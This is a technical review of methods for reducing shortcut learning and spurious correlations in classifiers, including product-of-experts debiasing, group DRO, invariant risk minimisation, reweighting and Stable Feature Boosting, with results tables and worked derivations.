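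They chose the strength of this penalty using the test sets, because none of their datasets had a separate development set with a similar shift, and they call the choice "an important caveat". The selected strengths ranged from 0.005 to 2.0, so a value that suits one dataset may be useless on another. To make the comparison fair, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues later tuned a method of their own the same way, and its score on one shifted test rose from 69.3% to 72.0%. Scores for learned-mixin with the penalty are best read as what the method can reach with help from the test data.

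### Results on four benchmarks

The other experiments used one new dataset and shifts that earlier researchers had built to expose shortcuts. The experiments date from 2019, when a typical main model was BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters.

VQA-CP is a dataset of questions about images, with different common answers to the same type of question in training and test. For instance, "tennis" is the most common answer to "What sport...?" in training, and "skiing" is the most common at test. The bias-only model received only the question type as input.

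HANS contains sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Models trained on MNLI tend to label all such pairs as entailment, because shared words are a good predictor of entailment in that dataset. The bias-only model used simple measures of word overlap.

Adversarial SQuAD adds a misleading sentence to passages that contain the answer to a question. The sentence shares many words with the question, and the bias-only model chose sentences by this kind of similarity.

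The new dataset, TriviaQA-CP, excludes all questions about one kind of thing, such as locations, from the training set and uses them as the test set. The bias-only model for this dataset used tags that mark names of people, places and so on.

Scores are again for shifted data, then in distribution. VQA-CP has only a shifted test set.

| Test | Ordinary training | Product | Learned-mixin | Learned-mixin with penalty |
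|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | 39.18 | 39.93 | 48.69 | 52.05 |
| HANS, recurrent network | 50.58 / 78.73 | 53.69 / 76.63 | 51.65 / 78.05 | 53.35 / 74.50 |
| HANS, BERT | 62.40 / 84.24 | 67.92 / 82.97 | 64.00 / 84.29 | 66.15 / 83.97 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 42.54 / 80.61 | 47.17 / 78.63 | 42.25 / 80.39 | 51.84 / 75.94 |
| TriviaQA-CP, locations | 41.23 / 59.27 | 44.42 / 60.02 | 41.15 / 61.64 | 47.77 / 57.74 |

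On VQA-CP, the plain product gained less than a point and learned-mixin gained more than nine, without any tuning. This may be because learned-mixin's weight, g, varies by example. It was 5.61 for "How many animals?", where the answer was the usual 2, and 0.17 for "How many birds?", where the answer was 17. The question type predicts the answer well for some images and poorly for others, and the plain product ignores this variation.

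Adversarial SQuAD shows the opposite pattern. Learned-mixin without the penalty was no better than ordinary training because g fell to an average of 0.13, and the nine-point gain appeared only with a penalty chosen on the test set. The bias-only model was also designed with knowledge of that set. It ignored pronouns and numbers because the misleading sentences never repeat the ones in the question. Without this adjustment, the gain with the penalty was under six points. On HANS with BERT, reweighting reached 69.19%, better than any of the products, although Clark and colleagues noted that results varied a lot between runs.

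Most of the gains came with lower in-distribution scores. On Adversarial SQuAD, learned-mixin with the penalty gained 9.3 points on the altered passages and lost 4.7 on ordinary ones, so it beats ordinary training only if more than a third of the passages are altered. For the product on HANS with BERT, that threshold is about 19%.

Part of this loss is unavoidable because the shortcut does help in distribution, but the artificial tests show that there is also another cause. Unbiased training had no useful token either, yet it scored about 1 to 3 points higher on shifted data than the best debiased model. This gap is consistent with the loss of training data from aligned examples.

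### Joint training and weak learners

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained the bias-only and main models at the same time. The two can share a sentence encoder, the part of the network that turns text into numbers. The bias-only model's loss does not update this encoder, since that would train the encoder to represent the shortcut. They also tested the debiased focal loss, a form of reweighting that multiplies each example's loss by (1 − b)^γ, where b is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. A larger γ reduces the influence of aligned examples more sharply.

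How far in-distribution accuracy fell depended heavily on the main model. On SNLI, another inference dataset, product training lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.5% to 90.1%. For InferSent, an older and weaker model, product training lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 80.4%, and the focal loss lowered it to 73.5%. But InferSent gained 4 to 5 points on the examples that a model given only the hypothesis gets wrong.

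Training a model to avoid one shortcut did not protect it against another. A BERT model trained not to rely on clues in the hypothesis did no better on HANS, where the shortcut is word overlap. Multiplying in a separate bias-only model for each shortcut improved scores on the tests for both shortcuts.

All of these methods require researchers to name the shortcut first. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) replaced the bias-only model with a weak learner, a small general-purpose model trained on the full input. They reasoned that a model with little capacity would mostly learn shortcuts. Their weak learner, a version of BERT with about 4 million parameters, reached 67% accuracy on MNLI. Among 1,000 of its most confident errors, 43% were contradiction predictions for hypotheses with a negation, and another 43% were entailment predictions for pairs with many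 shared words. Researchers had already identified both shortcuts by hand.

Half of the HANS pairs are true entailments, and the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer on the other half. Training with the weak learner raised BERT's accuracy on that second half from 26.7% to 56.4% but lowered it on the true entailments from 98.1% to 81.1%, so the average over HANS rose by about 6 points. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. Adding some of the ordinary loss to the product loss brought MNLI accuracy back up to 83.3% and kept about half of the gain on the pairs where the rule fails.

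A weak learner must also be weak enough. With one of 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the HANS pairs that defeat the rule, but 3% on the true entailments and 28% on MNLI, which is below chance for three labels. A model that large learns much of the core part too, and product training then divides that out along with the shortcut. (A related method, mixed capacity ensembles, trains the smaller and larger models together.)

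A bias-only model can be limited by its input as well as its size. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, compared several sizes and found that none was best for every shortcut. For word overlap in MNLI, a tiny BERT gave the largest gain on difficult examples but lowered in-distribution performance by almost 4 points. In a fact-checking task where models can guess from the claim without reading the evidence, a full-sized BERT worked best. It was given only the claim, so it could not learn to compare claim and evidence at any size.

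Some of the published gains have not replicated well. In *Guide the Learner*, Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023) reran several methods with six random seeds each. On HANS, the jointly trained product scored 63.6%, against 62.9% for ordinary BERT. This 0.7-point gain is well within the variation between runs and smaller than the 4.4 points Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had reported. The weak learner scored 68.0% on HANS but lost 3.6 points on MNLI. On a balanced version of the fact-checking test, where the claim alone is no help, the jointly trained product still gained almost 8 points.

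Modarressi and colleagues also argue that an example can be informative even when the bias-only model gets it right, because the main model may reach the same answer in another way. They compared which words influenced each model's prediction and used the product loss mainly where the two models relied on the same words. This raised accuracy on the balanced fact-checking test from 65.2% to 67.0%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points between runs.

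### Related methods for large language models

Product-of-experts debiasing was developed for classifiers, but similar methods appeared in language-model training in 2025 and 2026. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe the closest procedure in *Inoculation Adapters*. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that can be attached to a model or removed. They train one adapter on examples of an unwanted trait, freeze it, and attach it while training a second adapter on data that show both wanted and unwanted traits. They then remove the first adapter and keep the second. Because the frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it.

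In one test, the training data were French answers scrambled with a letter-shifting cipher. The wanted trait was speaking French, and the unwanted one was using the cipher. Models trained with the frozen adapter learned to answer in plain French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training data contained no unscrambled French.

The adapters change computations inside the network instead of multiplying its output probabilities, so the five-line derivation does not cover them, but their trade-offs are similar to those of the earlier methods. Across nine set-ups, the basic version strongly suppressed unwanted traits but also weakened the wanted ones. Another version uses learned gates to adjust the frozen adapter's strength for each input, much as g does in learned-mixin. It kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The confidence intervals were too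 wide to show how much either version improves on the best alternatives.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use mathematics closer to that of Clark and colleagues. They study the stage of training in which a language model learns to produce responses that earn a high reward. Let π₀(y | x) be the original model's probability of response y to prompt x, and r the reward. If training also penalises departures from the original model, with strength β, the best final model is

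π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

If the reward combines several behaviours, and these are statistically independent, the exponential splits into one factor for each. One can then divide out an unwanted behaviour by subtracting a score for it from the reward. (The reward often comes from a second model that has learned human preferences, and such reward models can exploit shortcuts of their own, such as response length, as Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) note in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*.)

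As before, independence matters because if clear answers also tend to contain lists, subtracting a score for lists removes some of the reward for clarity. Bhalla and colleagues tested the subtraction on an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned from its training data to overuse bold type, emoji and other formatting. It was among their most reliable methods for returning formatting to its earlier level, and it generally preserved accuracy on other tasks.

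## Using only what stays stable across settings

Training with a bias-only model requires a model of the shortcut. Other methods look for evidence of which features are stable and train the main model to use only those. The argument for them is that nobody knows in advance how the relation between the spurious part S and the label will change, so only the accuracy provided by the core part C is reliable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives the example of a network that learns from photographs of cows on green pasture and camels in deserts, then misclassifies a cow on a beach. The paper adds that researchers usually pool and shuffle data from different sources, which destroys the evidence of which relations vary between sources.

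Ignoring S lowers accuracy wherever the shortcut still holds, by 15 points in the earlier worked example. The methods below are designed to ignore S despite that loss. They differ in the extra information they use, which can be repeated pictures of the same object, labels for the spurious attribute, or data from several environments.

### Several photographs of the same person

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, divide the input into core features and style features, such as lighting, posture or image quality. Within each class, only the distribution of the style features can change between settings. Each image also has an identifier, ID, such as the name of the person it shows. In their model, the class and the identifier together determine the core features, but style also varies at random:

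core = k(Y, ID)

style = h(Y, ID, noise) + Δ

Here Δ is a shift that can differ between settings. If two photographs have the same label and show the same person, any difference between them is a difference in style, so a model that ignores style gives both the same output. The conditional variance penalty measures how far a model is from doing this:

penalty = average over groups j of [average over images i in group j of (f(xᵢ) − μⱼ)²]

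A group is a set of images with the same label and identifier. The model's output for image i is f(xᵢ) (in classifiers, the logit), and μⱼ is the mean output in group j. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times the penalty. An image that is alone in its group adds nothing to the penalty.

The method does not need the core features C and the style features S to be independent given the label. Style can depend on identity because the core features are constant within each group. But the penalty can only detect style features that vary within groups. If every picture of a person is outdoors, the penalty cannot use those pictures to detect whether the model relies on the background.

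Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also tried grouping by class alone, which did not help on shifted data. This is probably because people in the same class also differ in their core features, so the penalty suppresses core features as well as spurious ones.

They prove two guarantees. The first covers logistic regression when style affects the image linearly and can shift by any amount. Ordinary training then has an infinite worst-case loss. With an infinitely strong penalty and enough grouped examples, the loss approaches the lowest worst-case value that any such model can reach. The second covers small shifts and more general models. If ξ limits the size of the shift, measured against the natural variation of style within groups, then

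worst-case loss ≈ ordinary loss + √ξ × (standard deviation of the loss within groups).

This implies setting the penalty strength λ to √ξ for the largest expected shift. The approximation requires style to vary little within groups, and it ignores sampling error. Neither theorem covers deep networks under large shifts, so the evidence for that case is experimental.

In one experiment, a network learned to tell men from women in 16,982 CelebA portraits, where most of the men wore glasses and most of the women did not. Only 500 of the observations were grouped by person, and the method had no information that glasses mattered. The penalty raised the error on similar test images from 2.0% to 5.9%, but reduced it from 38.5% to 24.1% on images where only the women wore glasses. By the break-even rule, the penalty lowers the overall error if more than about 21% of the test images come from the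 second set.

The penalty can also help when the data distribution hasn't shifted. With fewer than 300 training pictures of ten people, it reduced the error rate for detecting glasses on all five training sets, for example from 18.1% to 15.1%.

### Independence within each class

Repeated pictures of the same object are often unavailable, but the training data may record the spurious attribute, S. Adversarial debiasing uses these records to train a second network that predicts S from the main model's internal representation, R. The main model learns to make this prediction fail, which pushes R towards independence from S.

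Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, argue that this is the wrong target. They propose independence given the label, R ⊥ S | Y, which is the separation criterion applied to the representation. A set of 200 photographs shows the difference:

| Background | Waterbirds | Landbirds |
|---|---|---|
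| Water | 90 | 10 |
| Land | 10 | 90 |

A perfect classifier classifies 90% of the photographs on water and 10% of those on land as waterbirds, because those are the shares that show waterbirds. Its predictions therefore depend statistically on the background even if it never uses the background. Plain independence between predictions and background would require the same percentage on both. If that were 50%, the classifier would have to misclassify at least 40 waterbirds in every 100 photographs on water and at least 40 landbirds in every 100 on land.

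No other percentage gives higher accuracy, so the limit on these photographs is 60%. On test data with four equal groups, the limit is 78%. The classifier would also have to use the background to meet the requirement, since it must treat the same kind of bird differently on water and on land. Requiring independence given the label doesn't rule out a perfect classifier, because its answer is constant within each class.

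Reimers and colleagues prove this for linear relationships. Suppose the label and the best prediction are both proportional to C, with the prediction equal to ζC, and S equals αC plus noise. The covariance between the prediction and S is then ζα Var(C), which is not zero if the data are biased. But the label determines C, so once the label is fixed, the prediction is constant and its covariance with S is zero.

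The proof assumes that the core part determines the label and that the classifier recovers it perfectly. An imperfect model that uses only C can still violate the conditional version, as the classifier of gulls and mallards did.

Their first experiment used 600 tiny images of crosses and squares. In the training set, every cross was green and every square violet, with some random variation in hue. In the test set, colour was independent of shape. Ordinary training reached 81.9% test accuracy. Adding a penalty on mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, lowered accuracy to 58.3%, while a conditional version of the penalty raised it to 84.0%. With another measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, the plain penalty gave 74.4% and the conditional one 84.6%.

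On photographs of cats and dogs, with fur colour as the shortcut, training with the conditional penalty gave accuracy up to 4.2 points higher than training with the plain one. Compared with ordinary training, it ranged from 1.0 point worse to 1.8 points better across eight training sets in which fur colour did not perfectly predict the animal, with only three runs for each. Much of its advantage over the plain penalty therefore came from the plain penalty reducing accuracy.

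### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, needs no labels for the spurious attribute, only training data divided into environments. It looks for a representation Φ of the input such that one classifier w, applied to Φ, is the best possible in every environment:

minimise the sum over environments e of Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every e,

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e.

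In Colored MNIST, a rule based on the digit satisfies the constraint because the digit indicates the right label 75% of the time in every environment. A rule based on colour violates it because the best prediction for red images differs between the two training environments. The odds that a red image has label 1 are 4 to 1 in the first and 9 to 1 in the second.

Minimising the loss in the worst training environment would not have the same effect. *Invariant Risk Minimization* shows that, under mild conditions, a solution to this minimisation is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. With any such weighting of the two training environments, colour agrees with the label 80% to 90% of the time and remains a better guide than the digit.

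The full problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

sum over e of [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)²]

Here Φ is the whole model and w is just a number that multiplies its output. If the slope is not zero in some environment, scaling the output up or down would reduce the loss, so the model is not optimal there. On Colored MNIST, this method scored 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% at test, about 6 points below the network trained on grey images.

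Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that IRM's success depends on having enough environments. In their model, the core and spurious features are Gaussian and independent given the label, and only the distribution of the spurious features changes. If the input is a linear function of the features, the best IRM solution uses only core features when there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses spurious features also satisfies the IRM constraint and has lower loss.

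Two spurious features can each be unstable across environments while their sum is stable. Suppose both features have variance 1, and their means in the positive class are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second. The means in the negative class are the negatives of these. In both environments, the sum then has a mean of 3 in the positive class and a variance of 2, so it adds three times its value to the logit.

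IRM would therefore accept the sum as stable. A classifier using only this sum is right 98.3% of the time in both environments, compared with 84.1% for a core feature with mean 1 and variance 1. If both spurious features reverse, the classifier's accuracy falls to 1.7%. A third environment in which both means are 1 would rule the sum out, because the correct multiplier there is 2 instead of 3. Colored MNIST meets this threshold, with two environments and a single spurious feature, but photographs probably have far more spurious features than a typical dataset has sources.

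With non-linear models, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses the spurious features only outside the regions where nearly all the training data lie. Its IRM penalty is close to zero, but in an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a model trained in the ordinary way. If the correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong on almost every example. This shows that the IRM penalty does not rule out such a predictor, but not that training would find it.

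Other results also suggest that IRM has difficulties in practice. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that the practical version of IRM can miss the invariance even in very simple problems like the ones that motivated it. It can then do worse than ordinary training in new environments, and it is very sensitive to sampling error. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original IRM code to a different version of the coloured digits and divided the data into environments in two ways. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either division, while training on grey images worked perfectly.

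### Reweighting by group

If the training data record the spurious attribute, a simpler option is to reweight the examples to remove its correlation with the label. In *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) derive a weight of 1/P(Y | S) for each example's loss, the inverse of how common its label Y is among examples with the same value of the spurious attribute S. Causal inference uses the same weights, under the name inverse probability weighting.

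In the set of 200 photographs, waterbirds on water get a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and landbirds on water get 1/0.1, or 10. The weighted totals are then 90/0.9 = 100 and 10/0.1 = 100. The totals on land are also equal, so the background no longer predicts the label. If C and S are also independent given the label, the logit from S is zero in the weighted data, and the best classifier uses C alone.

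One can also sample examples in proportion to these weights instead of multiplying their losses. The two methods are equivalent in expectation, but Do and colleagues often got better results from weighting the loss. They attribute this to sampling's repetition of a few rare examples, which reduces diversity. Sagawa and colleagues chose sampling, citing an earlier study that found it more effective. Fixed weights slow training because the aligned examples, which make up most of the data, barely change the model. To avoid this, Do and colleagues start with equal weights and move gradually to the final ones.

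### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Equal weights do not guarantee equal accuracy, since some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over models the maximum over groups g of the average loss in g

This is the same as preparing for the least favourable mixture of the groups. Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight for each group during training. At each step, they increase a group's weight according to its current loss, then update the model using the new weights.

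At first the method barely helped on CelebA. A large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones, so even its highest group loss is close to zero, which leaves the method almost nothing to reduce. The network still fails on new examples from the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit, either by penalising large network weights 1,000 to 10,000 times more strongly than usual or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

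| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on network weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Preventing a perfect fit makes ordinary training worse, because the model must then make some training errors, and getting the rare groups wrong raises the average loss least.

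Small groups are also easier to overfit. On Waterbirds, with group DRO and the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point below in the largest. Adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C here is a constant chosen by tuning, makes training focus more on the small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

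Sagawa and colleagues then tuned group DRO and balanced sampling, which draws equally from every group, and compared the two. Their third dataset, MNLI, was grouped by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation. Results are listed with worst-group accuracy first, then average accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 / 97.0 | 88.0 / 95.1 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
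| CelebA | 47.8 / 94.9 | 83.3 / 92.9 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MNLI | 66.4 / 82.8 | 64.8 / 81.2 | 77.7 / 81.4 |

On the two image datasets, balancing alone produced more than 85% of group DRO's gain. On MNLI, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It appears to have given the rare group too much weight at the expense of the others. Group DRO avoids this by adjusting the weights during training.

Group DRO also depends on the right choice of groups. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, give an example with two groups that each mix several combinations of label and shortcut:

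| | Share with label 1 when S = 0 | Share with label 1 when S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Group 2 | 0% | 50% |

The shortcut S takes each value equally often in both groups. Giving group 2 more weight increases the weight of examples with S = 1 and label 0, which conflict with the shortcut, but also of examples with S = 0 and label 0, which agree with it. Whatever the weights of the two groups, label 1 remains 50 percentage points more common when S = 1 than when S = 0. Zhou and colleagues therefore also weight individual examples within each group.

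### Recent comparisons with simple balancing

More elaborate methods have not clearly replaced balancing. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, compared 19 algorithms on text classification, including IRM, group DRO, adversarial training and resampling. The shortcut was the source of a text or an attribute such as its genre. In one task, a model detects mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes from different sites, and a site with many such mentions in training may have fewer later. They derive their target from a causal argument about what would change if a text had come from elsewhere, and it is again independence given the label. They conclude that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remains a strong baseline.

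*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists worst-group accuracies for simple group reweighting and group DRO on four datasets. Group DRO leads by 3.8 points on Waterbirds, 4.6 on CelebA and 8.1 on MNLI, but its figures on these three datasets are identical to those of Sagawa and colleagues from 2019, so they are not new evidence. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, reweighting leads by 72.0% to 70.0%, a difference about as large as the reported uncertainty of either figure.

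In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), ordinary training on a selected tenth of the data beat every other debiasing method on three of four image datasets. On the fourth, Waterbirds, a baseline that used group labels did slightly better.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested harder conditions, with little data and a very strong shortcut. Methods based on explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and a method that retrains only the last layer on balanced data. The most consistent explanation-based method adds altered copies of training images to break the correlation, without needing group labels. But group DRO may have been at a disadvantage, because Delzer and Bender applied it to a network that had already learned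 the shortcut, while Sagawa and colleagues used it from the start.

Group labels are the main cost of reweighting and group DRO. *FairDropout* (2025) notes that labelling groups by hand takes expertise in the task and is prohibitively expensive for large datasets. Labelling only the validation set, the data used to choose settings, is much cheaper and may be enough. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses group labels from the validation set alone to weight individual training examples, and it matches or beats several methods that use labels for the whole training set. (Other methods try to infer the groups without any labels.)

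Even methods that train without group labels often rely on them for tuning. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used worst-group validation accuracy to choose the best version of every method it compared, including those trained without group labels. Delzer and Bender found that such selection becomes unreliable when the validation set has few examples from the rare groups. If a group has only ten validation examples, one more mistake lowers its accuracy by ten points, which is more than the gap between balanced sampling and group DRO on either Waterbirds or CelebA.

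## Keeping the spurious part and relearning how to use it

The methods above try to keep the spurious part S out of the final prediction, which lowers accuracy wherever S adds information about the label. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing S can lower accuracy even when it adds no information, because removal changes how a model generalises from limited data. Their remedy transfers what the model learned from S to the core features. A later method, Stable Feature Boosting, keeps S in the model and uses unlabelled data to relearn how S relates to the label in each new environment.

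### How removing a shortcut can raise the error

Khani and Liang analyse linear regression without noise. The target y is a weighted sum of the core features z₁, z₂ and so on, and the spurious feature s is another weighted sum of them. The core features determine y exactly, so core sufficiency holds. But there are more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. They assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, a tendency that earlier research had found in gradient descent.

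Their simplest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂, with y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training point is z = (1, 0), where s = 1 and y = 2, so the model learns nothing directly about z₂.

- Without s, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂.
- With s, the model can put weight 1 on z₁ and weight 1 on s, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Because s contains αz₂, the model now predicts 2z₁ + αz₂.

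The correct weight on z₂ is 2. Removing s raises the error if α is between 0 and 4, because α is then closer to 2 than 0 is. Otherwise, removing s lowers the error or leaves it unchanged.

The general result has the same form. Let w be the model's weight on s, and let s_u and y_u be the parts of s and y that come from directions the training data don't cover. Then

error with s − error without s = w² E[s_u²] − 2w E[s_u y_u].

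Using s lowers the error if w is not too large and s is related to y in the same way in the uncovered directions as in the covered ones. Removing s can therefore help one group and hurt another if the groups vary in different directions.

Balancing the data does not determine whether removing s helps or hurts, because it fixes only the relation between s and y, not what happens in directions the training data does not cover. For almost any list of targets and spurious values, Khani and Liang can construct two test sets with exactly that list, one where removing s helps and one where it hurts. This remains true when s and y are independent in training and at test.

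Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. Suppose y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the two spurious features are s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. A model trained on the single example (z₁, z₂, z₃) = (1, 0, 0) puts weight 2/3 on each of z₁, s₁ and s₂. Removing s₂ raises the weight on s₁ to 1. The model's effective weight on z₂ then falls from −2 to −3, further from the correct value of 2.

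### Robust self-training

Khani and Liang use robust self-training to remove s without losing its benefit. They first train a model that uses s on the labelled data, then use it to label a large set of unlabelled examples. They then train a new model, without s, on both sets. In the two-feature example, an unlabelled example with z = (0, 1) has s = α, so the first model labels it α. The new model learns from such labels to put weight α directly on z₂. With enough unlabelled examples, the two models make the same predictions in this linear setting, but changing s doesn't affect the new one. Because the new model learns to match the first model's predictions, it also copies the first model's mistakes.

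The experiments used small classifiers with few labels. In CelebA, the task was to detect lipstick in a photograph, and the spurious feature was a separate input recording whether the person wore earrings. The models had 1,000 labelled photographs and 50,000 unlabelled ones.

| Group | Share of data | Accuracy with earrings input | Accuracy without it | Robust self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
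| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Removing the input lowered average accuracy by one point but raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points, so the case against removal depends on which of the two matters more. Self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept nearly all of the worst group's gain, which the linear theory does not predict. The removal was also incomplete, since the earrings were still visible in the photographs.

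Khani and Liang also trained a classifier to detect toxic comments, treating 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", as spurious. Replacing these terms with a neutral token lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among non-toxic comments, the largest accuracy gap between terms fell from 20.5 points to 1.8, and among toxic ones it fell from 70.1 to 28.4. Accuracy on comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points for non-toxic comments and fell by 40 points for toxic ones.

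Self-training brought average accuracy on this task back up to only 89.6%. Khani and Liang found that some comments are toxic only in relation to particular identity terms, and that some of the labels are biased. The rest of the comment, without its identity terms, therefore does not always determine the label, so part of the loss was unavoidable.

In another experiment, which used pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the models with and without the spurious input shrank as the number of labelled examples grew. So the argument for keeping features that add no information applies mainly when labels are scarce.

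### Relearning the shortcut without labels

Stable Feature Boosting, the method proposed in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, applies when S adds information but its relation to the label has changed. Suppose a model moves to a new environment with no labelled data. The model has learned P(Y | C) in training, and the unlabelled examples show how often each combination of C and S occurs. The goal is to find P(Y | C, S) there.

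In general, P(Y | C) and the frequencies of C and S are not enough to learn how to use S. Suppose C and S are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. If Y = C × S, then S = 1 is evidence for label 1. If Y = C × (1 − S), then S = 1 is evidence against label 1. P(Y | C) and the frequencies of C and S are the same in both cases, so no method could tell the cases apart from this information.

The theorem behind Stable Feature Boosting excludes such cases with three conditions:

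- C is stable: P(Y | C) is the same in every environment.
- C and S are complementary: they are independent given the label within each environment.
- C is informative: it helps predict the label in the new environment.

The method relies on pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model produces for unlabelled data. For each example, draw a pseudo-label Ŷ at random, with probability P(Y=1 | C) of being 1. Let ε₁ be the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on examples whose true label is 1, and ε₀ their accuracy on the others. Among examples with a given value of S,

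P(Ŷ=1 | S) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, S) × P(Y=1 | S) + P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, S) × P(Y=0 | S)

= ε₁ × P(Y=1 | S) + (1 − ε₀) × P(Y=0 | S).

The second line requires independence given the label. The pseudo-label depends only on C, so once the true label is fixed, its accuracy must not vary with S. Solving for the unknown probability gives the correction formula:

P(Y=1 | S) = (P(Ŷ=1 | S) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

The formula uses ε₀ and ε₁, which can be computed without true labels if the core predictor's probabilities f(C) are correct. In that case, ε₁ = E[f(C)²] / E[f(C)], and replacing f(C) with 1 − f(C) gives ε₀. Neither this step nor the proof that the denominator is positive assumes that C and S are independent given the label; the proof requires only that C is informative. The final step does assume independence, because it adds the logits from C and S and subtracts the logit of the base rate.

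### Checking the correction by hand

Suppose the classes are balanced and the core part indicates the true label 75% of the time. The pseudo-label also matches the label the core part indicates 75% of the time. The pseudo-label is correct when both it and the true label match the indicated label or neither does, so its accuracy is 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%.

Now take a shortcut value, such as a red digit, for which the true probability of label 1 is 10%. The share of pseudo-labels equal to 1 among these examples is

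0.625 × 0.10 + 0.375 × 0.90 = 40%,

and the correction returns

(0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.025 / 0.25 = 10%.

Without the correction, the combined classifier would give red a logit of only −0.41. It would follow the core part whenever color and the core part disagreed, so its accuracy would stay at 75%. The corrected logit is −2.20, which outweighs the core part's 1.10. If green is equally strong evidence for label 1, accuracy rises to 90%. A model can thus learn to use a strong shortcut from a weaker but stable predictor.

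This estimate needs more data because dividing by 0.25 multiplies sampling errors by four. If chance raised the observed share from 40% to 42%, the estimate would rise from 10% to 18%. When the core part is right only 60% of the time, the denominator is 0.04, which multiplies errors by 25.

### The algorithm

Stable Feature Boosting learns core and spurious features from several labelled environments. It minimises the losses of the core predictor and the combined predictor in each environment. One penalty favours a stable core predictor, and another favours independence between the two sets of features within each class. The main experiments used the stability penalty from invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The core predictor must then be calibrated, meaning, for instance, that about 75% of the examples to which it gives a 75% probability of label 1 have that label.

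In the new environment, the method has five steps:

1. Compute the core predictor's probability for each unlabelled example.
2. Estimate ε₀ and ε₁ from these probabilities.
3. Train a classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the spurious features alone.
4. Correct its output with the formula, setting negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1.
5. Combine the core and spurious predictions by adding their logits.

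Step 3 trains the spurious classifier separately because the core predictor already predicts its own pseudo-labels as well as possible. If the combined prediction were trained to match them, the best solution would be to ignore S.

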